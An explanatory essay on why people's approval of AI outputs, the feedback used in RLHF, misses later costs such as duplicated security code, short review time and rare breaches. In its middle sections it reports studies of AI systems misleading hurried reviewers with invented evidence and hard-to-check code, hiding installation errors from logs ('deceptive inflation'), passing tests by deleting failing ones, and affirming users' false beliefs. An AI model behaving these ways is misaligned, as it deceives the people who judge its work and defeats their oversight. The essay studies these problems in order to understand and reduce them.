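A shop owner who accepts Patch A may be biased, knowing about the later repairs but giving them too little weight because they come later. The owner may instead be uninformed and not know about the repairs. Or the owner may plan to sell the shop, so somebody else will pay for them.

A biased owner may choose better before the temptation arises, while an uninformed owner needs someone to point out the duplicated code. If somebody else will pay for the repairs, neither remedy helps, and the developer has to either charge the owner for them or ask the person who will pay.

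The approval alone doesn't reveal which explanation is right. On present benefit and maintenance alone, where Patch A's extra 20 now costs 45 later, the owner picks A if

β × k × s × 45 < 20

Here β is the weight the owner gives to a cost because it is not immediate, k is the share of the repairs the owner knows about, and s is the share of the bill the owner pays or cares about. Each lies between 0 and 1. Their product replaces the earlier weight w, so the owner again picks A when the product is below 0.44. Any one of the three can bring it that low, as can three milder problems together, since 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 is just low enough.

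### Discounting with and without reversals

Economists traditionally assume exponential discounting, in which each period counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Liang and colleagues' formula for a user's utility works this way, and economists usually write δ for their γ:

value = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

Here u₀ is how good or bad things are now, u₁ is how good or bad they are in the next period, and so on. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so the passage of time alone gives no one a reason to abandon a plan.

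Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one parameter:

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

In the standard formula for present bias, a β below 1 reduces the value of everything after the present by the same extra fraction. Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula in 1968, Laibson brought it into behavioural economics in 1997, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) applied it to people who do not foresee their own bias.

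Suppose removing the duplicated password checks takes 10 hours this week, and every week of delay adds 10% because the surrounding code keeps growing. Let β be 0.88 and δ be 1. A month ahead, the owner compares 0.88 × 10 = 8.8 with 0.88 × 11 = 9.7 and plans to do the work in the earlier week. When that week arrives, the 10 hours count in full and the 11 hours still count as 9.7, so the owner postpones the job.

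An owner who doesn't foresee the bias will postpone the job again every week. After ten postponements, the job takes 26 hours, although the owner only ever chose to wait one more week and never preferred a 26-hour job to a 10-hour one. A fairly mild bias can therefore do a lot of harm when a person faces the same small temptation repeatedly. A single choice between two patches is different, because all the later harm counts against one of the options.

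### How strong present bias is in experiments

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) measured β using tedious tasks. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The tasks were copying a line of blurry Greek letters with an on-screen keyboard and completing four rows of Tetris. Each task took just under a minute.

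In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, with the first batch due that day, they divided them again. Depending on the decision, each task done in week 2 saved between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. Each participant then had to carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the choices changed people's work schedules but not their pay.

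Participants allocated about 9% more work to week 2 when they decided a week ahead than when they decided on the day. When the same people divided money between dates, the bias almost disappeared. The estimate of β was 0.974 across all delays, and 0.988 for three-week delays, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Augenblick and colleagues report the same contrast in their 2015 published version. One likely reason is that people can save or borrow money, but not effort on a task like Tetris, so the day a payment arrives need not be the day they enjoy it.

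*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) pools 220 estimates from 28 articles on experiments in which people divided a budget of money or work between dates, and calculates the average present-bias parameter, β, in two ways.

| | Weighted by precision | Also allowing for differences between studies |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.99 | 0.95 |
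| Money | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Work | 0.91 | 0.88 |

They also found modest signs that researchers were more likely to report results that show a bias. After two of their three corrections for this selective reporting, the estimates of β for work were 0.90 and 0.93, but after the third the estimate was 0.99, or practically no bias. Imai and colleagues likewise say in their 2021 abstract that the difference between money and other rewards shrinks after correction.

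### Bias alone is unlikely to explain Patch A

An owner who knows about all the repairs, will do or pay for them all, and has a δ of 1 prefers Patch A only if β is below 0.44. The average estimates of β are all well above that. If the owner will do the repairs personally, the estimate for work, 0.88, is the better guide, and it makes A worth 47 and B worth 67. If the owner will hire a programmer, a β of 0.98 makes A worth 41 and B worth 65. At 0.88, bias changes the choice only when A's immediate benefit exceeds B's by between 40 and 45, and in the example the difference is 20. An owner who also expected to bear the whole cost of a breach would choose A only if β were below 0.25.

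Missing information alone can lead an owner to pick A. An owner with no present bias (a β of 1) picks A if they notice less than 44% of the repairs, and one who can't read code may notice none. An owner with a β of 0.88 picks A if they overlook half.

Bias could still be a factor, because individuals differ from the averages and some owners may be far more biased than most. Reddinger (2025) also suggests that many experiments understate the bias. Workers in his study divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and showed far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, any one decision made on the day had only a 9% chance of counting, whereas an owner who accepts a patch is certain to get it.

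Setting δ to 1 is also a strong assumption. If the repairs are due in two years, a steady discount rate of 50% a year gives them a weight of 1/1.5², or about 0.44. Augenblick and colleagues' money results are consistent with yearly rates between 40% and 140%, although they caution that their experiment was not designed to measure this precisely. An owner that impatient might well choose A, but would also have chosen it a month earlier, so this would not be present bias.

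These estimates come from people scheduling chores and payments. None of the experiments measured β in people rating AI outputs, so applying the figures to approval is an assumption. People who press Tab within seconds to accept a suggestion may be more impulsive than participants moving a slider in a laboratory, or they may not be thinking about later costs.

Where present bias does matter, a commitment made in advance may help. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their early plan or their later revision was more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59% favored the early plan, and they tended to be people whose choices had shown present bias. Hardly anyone would pay to favor the early plan. A shop owner could make a similar commitment by telling the assistant, before seeing any patches, never to duplicate security code.

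### What happens when approvers learn more

In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, buyers rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback much lower once they learned what they had bought. The same people gave both ratings within a few minutes and were still the ones paying, so the most natural explanation for the drop is that they had new information.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) changed what people believed about an AI system before asking for their preferences. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster legal driving and the other more cautious legal driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

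The people who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). This was reasonable, because a driver who might make mistakes should keep further from danger. The effect was small, though, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The team recruited 259 people, kept 46 in each group after attention checks and balancing, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The study also concerned beliefs about a car's ability, not beliefs about next year's repairs. It supports the modest claim that approval depends on what people expect to happen next, and that a developer can change those expectations with little effort.

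### Why annotators are a different case

An annotator paid a few dollars to compare the two patches will never repair either of them. The annotator's own later burden is therefore zero, whatever the value of β. Neither a perfectly patient annotator nor a very impulsive one has a personal reason to prefer Patch B, so it would be a mistake to call them present-biased about the repairs.

Many annotators presumably try to judge well anyway, because they are conscientious or because the developer checks their work. But conscientious annotators follow their instructions, and if they are told to pick the patch that better fits the owner's request, the polished one may be the correct choice.

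Annotators can still be present-biased about their own effort. Looking for duplicated code is tiring now, while any reward for being careful, such as a renewed contract, comes later. Checking patches all afternoon is much like copying Greek letters, so the estimates of present bias for work may fit the annotator's decision better than the owner's.

A developer could give annotators a stake by paying them a bonus some months later if the patch they preferred had proved easy to maintain. The estimates for money suggest that present bias would barely weaken such a bonus, though ordinary impatience would weaken it more. At Augenblick and colleagues' daily δ of about 0.998, a $10 bonus due in three months is worth about $8.35 today. The developer would also need a reliable record of repairs, which takes time to build and requires the difficult work of tracing each repair to its cause.

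Some users also have little stake in what happens after they approve something. An employee who accepts a patch and moves to another team next month has little more reason than an annotator to care about its upkeep. A freelancer paid by the hour might even earn money from repairing it.

### How Claude users rated potentially harmful conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users' conversations with Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues were conspiring against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

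A smaller AI model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arose, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the rest. Severe potential was rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common type, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300.

The approval results come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up with the average for the whole sample.

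| | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the bottom two rows partly follow from how the team identified the cases. The signs of harm often included expressions of regret, such as users saying of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me", and people who have just told Claude that they regret taking its advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The study also didn't compare ratings of the same conversation before and after the user had acted, so we can't conclude from these rows that approval falls once people have faced the consequences.

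The exception for false beliefs is more informative. These cases required signs that users had adopted a belief or acted on it, but not that they regretted it. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Some lost money or became isolated, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed. Present bias can't easily explain why people approve of advice after it has begun to harm them, but ignorance can, because they didn't recognise their losses as the result of a mistake. If asked again a month later, these users might still have approved.

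Some of the harm may also fall on other people. When users relied on Claude for moral judgements, those judgements were most often about another person in their lives. If Claude wrongly calls a user's partner a narcissist, the partner could lose a lot but can't rate the conversation.

The data are observational, so they cannot show that disempowerment potential caused the higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users may have liked these conversations because they were longer, warmer or more decisive, and some people who want to hand over a decision may have good reasons. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad conversations.

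The team also tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies. This did not much change how common such replies were. The reward model therefore did not favor them as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

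The study is only indirect evidence about the login page. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations in the December sample, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The classifiers screened for distorted beliefs, values and personal decisions, so they could have rated a conversation that produced badly duplicated code as harmless.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

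Researchers could adapt the Greek-letter experiment to software. They would pay programmers a fixed fee to build a small application over several weeks. For each feature, an assistant would offer a quick patch and a tidy one. The quick patch would save time on the day of delivery but add 45 minutes of repair work three weeks later. By varying the time saved, the researchers could find each programmer's switching point, the smallest saving for which they would choose the quick patch.

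The experimenters would randomly vary whether programmers chose a week ahead or on the day, whether the assistant stated the repair time, and whether the programmer or another participant would do the repairs. That makes eight groups, but four are enough to show the idea. The predictions assume that δ is 1 and that a minute of work is equally unpleasant whenever it is done.

| When they choose | Told the repair time | Who repairs | Switching point (minutes) |
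|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | Yes | The programmer | 45 |
| On the day | Yes | The programmer | 45 × β |
| A week ahead | No | The programmer | 45 × k |
| A week ahead | Yes | Someone else | 45 × s |

Choosing a week ahead removes β from the comparison, because the time saved and the repairs are both in the future. If β is 0.88, programmers who choose on the day should switch at about 40 minutes. If those who don't know the repair time switch at 15, they are acting as if they expected only a third of the repairs. Every choice should take effect, to avoid the weakness Reddinger identified. The researchers should also record how busy programmers expected to be and how busy they were, since a programmer whose week turns out busier than expected may abandon a plan without being biased.

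Paid annotators who never work on the application could also compare the same patches. If they chose like the programmers who left the repairs to someone else, that would support the explanation that approvers lack a stake in the outcome. If telling them the repair time alone made them choose like the programmers who did their own repairs, developers could keep using annotators and give them better information.

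Present bias would be the hardest of the three to detect. If switching points typically varied by 15 minutes from one programmer to another, the researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-minute difference, but only about ten per group to detect a 20-minute difference.

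## How much a reviewer can see in the time available

An owner who misses the duplicated password checks in Patch A might find them by looking longer. But people who approve AI work rarely have much time, and if they decide within ten minutes, a fault that takes an hour to find can't affect their decision.

Suppose the shop owner asks a programmer to look over Patch A before accepting it. The times in this table are invented.

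| Check | Time | Result for Patch A |
|---|---|---|
| Log in with a right and a wrong password | 2 minutes | It works |
| Read the assistant's summary | 3 minutes | It covers every option the owner mentioned |
| Read all the code | 30 minutes | The same check appears in five files |
| Compare the code with the library's documentation | 1 hour | It uses the library in an unintended way |
| Try to break in | 1 day | It may have a security hole |

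A programmer with ten minutes can finish only the top two checks, and Patch A passes both. Spending the time on quick checks is sensible because they catch many bad patches. But a version of Patch A without the duplicated code would get the same results, so the approval is no evidence about duplication. The programmer judges what shows quickly and assumes the rest is about as good.

Judging code by its summary often works for human programmers, since those who explain their work clearly tend to write decent code. It is less safe for an assistant trained on approvals, because training rewards better summaries whether or not the code improves.

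### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people judge AI outputs under a time limit. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of that in three minutes, so the readers had to rely partly on how the argument sounded.

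In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. They could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the people who built the set of problems, working without a time limit, had written an average of 34 per problem.

The team then trained the models with RLHF. For programming, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. Passing those tests correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than being correct did (0.49).

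The next table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues highlight increases of 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. The models' accuracy barely changed. After models were trained on the reward for this reading task, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

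The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. In one published pair of wrong programs, the students found the fault only in the untrained model's version, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's version passed 26.8%.

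In the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly, for example with statistics. It also argued more consistently, while the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a contradiction that a reader can notice without opening the passage.

### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from serious bugs. During training for the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The assistant saw only the opening of each passage. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, according to a check with GPT-4o, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the assistant could do little except guess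 and argue well.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the version that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the assistant reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose above 70% during training, compared with about 50% in the original set-up, the same as guessing.

However, they also cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy fell back almost to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the assistant could not learn to be right, but it only partly explains the original result. The newer model or the new prompts must also have helped remove that pattern, and the team didn't test them separately.

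Chandna and colleagues repaired only this one setting and ran no human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired assistant's wrong answers. An assistant that is right more often could still be more convincing when it is wrong. In the programming task, the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming result.

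Wen and colleagues replied that they used a flawed reward by design, with a reward model that lacks the passage standing in for people in a hurry, who can't check a long text either. They added that they had neither prompted the assistant to deceive people nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. The critics object that the paper never mentions the missing passages. The reward model is also too weak a stand-in, since a reader with three minutes can at least look up a quotation and the model could not.

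The dispute is about what RLHF did to the models, so it doesn't affect the "before" column of the table. Before the models were trained on approval, people with three minutes approved more than 40% of the wrong answers, and students with ten minutes approved about 30% of the wrong programs. The "after" column shows that training can produce outputs that fool hurried reviewers much more often, but it is poor evidence that a competent developer's RLHF would do so, at least for the reading task.

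### Confident phrasing

Reviewers who can't check a claim may judge it by its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with the chatbots of the time. The researchers secretly instructed the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of annotators marked errors in the answers and another rated their overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

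Annotators missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Cautious wording led them to report more factual errors than they did in ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Ratings of assertiveness and quality also had a correlation of 0.68, although this could partly be because good answers sound more assertive.

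Asking annotators narrower questions may not remove the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different request. Annotators marked these answers as containing more factual errors, even though the mismatch made them irrelevant, not less accurate. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then influences their answers to specific questions. The narrow questions that OpenAI substituted for its broad question about harm might have had the same weakness.

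These models are long out of date, and the researchers did their own checks knowing what they hoped to find. The experiment is best read as early evidence that tone can affect error detection, and its numbers may not hold for current assistants. The same effect could easily occur with software, though. An assistant usually delivers a patch with a message describing what it has done, and it can write "The login page is now secure" just as quickly when that is false. An owner who can't read code has little else to judge.

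### When the approver sees only the log

More time doesn't help an approver who never sees the relevant evidence. An agent may run hundreds of commands to complete a task and show the user only a short report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. The approver relies on a belief about the state of the world, as in Liang and colleagues' foresight value, but here the belief comes from an observation such as a log. Standard RLHF trains the assistant to increase the value the approver perceives, on the assumption that it is the true value.

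In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install graphics software on a user's computer, and the user sees only the log. Not trying to install it is worth 0, and a failed installation is worth −5. The assistant can also hide a failure by switching off error messages, which is worth −6 because the user dislikes a hidden failure even more. The extra penalty could be any size, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried.

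Let p be the probability, in the user's mind, that a silent log hides a failure:

perceived value of a silent log = −6p

perceived value of an openly reported failure = −5

A hidden failure therefore looks better than a reported one as long as p is below 5/6, or 83%. A successful installation produces the same message either way, so hiding error messages doesn't lower the assistant's rating when the installation works. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide them unless the user is extremely suspicious. Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation.

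Extreme suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation nearly always fails, so the assistant shouldn't attempt it. A user who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −5.4. Trying, failing and reporting the failure earns the assistant −5, which is slightly better, so it learns to attempt the installation anyway. The team calls this overjustification, which means giving up real value to look better.

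When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this problem, the agents switched from hiding errors to reporting them where the formula predicted. The experiment involved no people, and real users don't assign exact probabilities to what a silent log means. But the argument requires only that two results look alike to the approver and differ in value, which is common in software. For example, a test report with no failures can mean that the code works or that the assistant deleted the failing test.

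An extra hour with the same log wouldn't help the user, but turning the error messages back on would. The team also tried building the user's beliefs into the training algorithm. This led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though one of the three was luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to determine which behaviour was best. To use this method, developers would also need to know what users believe, which is harder to find out than what a log omits.

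### How much professional reviewers find

The students in the programming experiment caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF. The tasks were self-contained exercises, where a fault eventually produces a wrong answer. Security holes are harder to find because a program can do everything its owner wants and still let an attacker in. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. A shop owner who pays for one security review of Patch A should expect the review to miss something.

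These reviewers also had only one task, whereas reviewers in a company have to divide their attention among many changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026, by which time the company had reached its target.

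Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages alone don't show the full change because the total grew so much. The following table converts them to counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

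| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but they could not keep pace. Most of their extra approvals came without a comment, and about nine times as many changes went through with no human review.

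A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and He and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent. But the typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If reviewers had spent the same total time on twice as many pull requests of the larger size, their time per line would have fallen by about 70%.

The company's usual measures showed no harm. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is little evidence about a change like Patch A, whose five copies of the password check would work for the two weeks in which the team looked for follow-up fixes. He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. They also consider the company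 unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for the tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in open-source projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14%, close to the figure for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Whether the agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

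People can also keep reviewing work but do it less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study, tracked tens of thousands of merged pull requests per quarter. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

Some companies now want no human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbids people to review the code. Adding an AI reviewer is a milder response, but it doesn't necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with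 about 14% more comments on each. The extra work may still be worthwhile if AI reviewers find defects that people miss.

### What a longer look would reveal

Some of what hurried reviewers miss is in the material they are given. In the reading experiment, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers, so the information was there for anyone who could read the whole passage. More time also allows more tests. If a wrong program fails on one input in ten, three randomly chosen tests will expose it 27% of the time, and 34 tests will do so 97% of the time.

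In an hour or two, a reviewer would probably notice Patch A's duplicated code and odd use of the library. These cause its later maintenance cost of 60 and its cost of 20 to outside maintainers. But a reviewer who notices them may still not know how large those costs will be. For example, five copies of a password check are harmless if the password rules never change, and the owner may know more than the reviewer about whether they will.

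Other costs would stay hidden however long the reviewer looked. A reviewer can't find a command that is missing from the log, or foresee a change that the library's maintainers haven't decided on yet. A reviewer who studies one patch closely can find a particular security hole, but would need to look at many patches to learn how often ones that look equally safe lead to a breach. More time also doesn't give a reviewer a reason to care about costs that fall on strangers.

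Careful review is not always worth its cost. Suppose it costs 10 per patch and finds the problems in a patch like Patch A 70% of the time, and that the owner then switches to one like Patch B. The switch is worth 76 when everyone's costs are counted, so reviewing a patch as bad as Patch A gains 0.7 × 76, or about 53, on average before the cost of the review. Reviewing every patch carefully therefore pays for itself only if more than about 19% of patches are that bad. If the share is 5%, the owner will lose money by doing so, and a quick glance is the reasonable choice even though it misses most of Patch A's faults.

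A careful verdict is worth more to a developer collecting training data than to a company reviewing a patch. The company's reviewer improves only that patch, while a verdict that trains a reward model affects how the assistant writes many later ones. If the careful verdict made even a hundred later patches better by 1 each, the gain would be ten times the value of the time spent on it. Developers therefore have a good reason to give annotators much more time than a busy company can give its reviewers, provided the annotators can see what the assistant did.

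## Why many good approvals say little about rare, severe defects

If a hundred shops have used patches like Patch A without a breach, that is only weak evidence that such patches are safe. Even if each shop had a 1% chance of a breach, all hundred would avoid one 37% of the time.

### How many clean results are enough

Suppose each use of a product fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses all pass without a failure is

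(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, 50 uses pass without failure about 60% of the time. To find out how high the rate could still be after a clean record, statisticians look for the p at which that record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the answer is roughly

95% upper bound = 3/n

By the rule of three, it takes about 300 uses without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%.

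In the login example, one "use" is the whole life of one patch in one shop. A breach costs 4,000, so the risk of one adds 40 to Patch A's expected cost and 4 to Patch B's.

| Patches without a breach | Chance of this record if the rate is 1% (Patch A) | Chance if it is 0.1% (Patch B) | Upper bound on the rate | Expected breach cost at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 6% | 240 |
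| 300 | 5% | 74% | 1% | 40 |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 4 |

After 50 clean patches, an owner still can't rule out an expected loss of 240, which is more than twice the present benefit of either patch.

The upper bound is pessimistic, and an owner who knows something else about the patch can make a better estimate. Suppose the owner knows that the rate is either 1% or 0.1% and thinks the two equally likely. Fifty clean patches raise the probability of the lower rate only to 61%, but 300 raise it to 94%.

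The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and that somebody notices each failure. If 3,000 shops share one faulty library, an attacker who finds the fault can hit all of them, so their clean record is closer to one independent result than to 3,000.

A large developer can collect many approvals, since Cursor's Tab feature alone handles over 400 million requests a day. But a patch counts as a clean result only after it has been exposed to attackers for a while without a breach. A user who presses Tab approves the code before that exposure begins, so even 400 million such approvals would provide no clean results.

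### What a reward model learns from ordinary cases

Suppose the developer waits until the end of each patch's life to ask owners for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every owner who has had a breach gives a thumbs-down. Among the rest, 97% give a thumbs-up to the polished Patch A and 95% to the plainer Patch B.

approval of A = 0.99 × 97% = 96.0%

approval of B = 0.999 × 95% = 94.9%

A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score A higher. The loss of 4,000 counts as one thumbs-down, just as an owner's dislike of the page's layout does, so a small difference in ordinary satisfaction outweighs it.

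Even if users were equally satisfied with both kinds of patch in ordinary use, their ratings would contain little information about the risk. If half the patches are like A, half are like B, and only a breach produces a thumbs-down, learning to tell the two kinds apart lowers the model's average prediction error (the logarithmic loss used in training) by about 0.002. Learning ordinary preferences on which people agree 73% of the time lowers it by about 0.11, roughly fifty times as much. A model can therefore predict approval very well while having learned almost nothing about breaches, even before anyone optimises an assistant against the model's errors.

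The developer could instead ask owners how much they gained or lost. Counting only present benefit and breaches, B is worth 16 more than A on average. But a few breaches largely determine A's average, and with 1,000 patches of each kind, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 13. The developer would need more than 5,000 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the odds of a breach were known, giving them to the reward model directly would require far less data.

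### How people judge rare losses from experience

People who learn about risks from their own experience also tend to underweight rare events. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students in Haifa, using six problems that each offered a choice between two options. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money.

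In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who learned from the buttons.

Written odds can lead to the opposite mistake. In another problem, students chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4, which is worth 3.2 on average. Only 36% of those who read the odds chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who used the buttons. The readers behaved as if the 20% chance of winning nothing were larger than it was. A shop owner who reads about a 0.1% risk might similarly pay too much to avoid it.

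Much of the difference came from how little the students sampled. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per option, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the button group, 78% of the students encountered the rare event less often than its probability implied. Someone who has accepted 15 patches like Patch A has even less evidence of the risk, because there is an 86% chance that none of the 15 leads to a breach.

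Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error alone explains why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it does, so people may be responding sensibly to unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. Showing approvers a larger sample should solve the problem if Fox and Hadar are right, but if Barron and Ursino are right, some approvers would remain too relaxed even after seeing breaches as often as they really occur.

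Stating the odds once may not be enough either. When people repeatedly choose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they at first prefer the certain loss but switch to the gamble within about five rounds of feedback. A security warning on every patch could similarly lose its effect.

These experiments involved small sums, and their "rare" events were fairly common, with probabilities between 2.5% and 20% in Hertwig and colleagues' study. No participants had to approve software. Applying the results to a 1% risk of a breach is an extrapolation, but the sampling problem gets worse at lower probabilities.

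### Code that works and is insecure

Concern about AI-written code is older than coding agents. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites two milder early findings, an experiment in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs and a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The tools in all of these studies are now long out of date.

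More recent studies give an agent a whole task and test the result for both function and security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built from 186 feature requests in open-source projects. The agent that wrote the most working code, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of them. Roughly four in five of its working solutions therefore had a vulnerability, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security.

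The benchmark shows that an approver learns very little about whether a feature is secure by checking whether it works. Its failure rates don't apply to ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had once written insecurely and later fixed. The original human versions would have scored 0%, so the results don't show that agents are worse than people.

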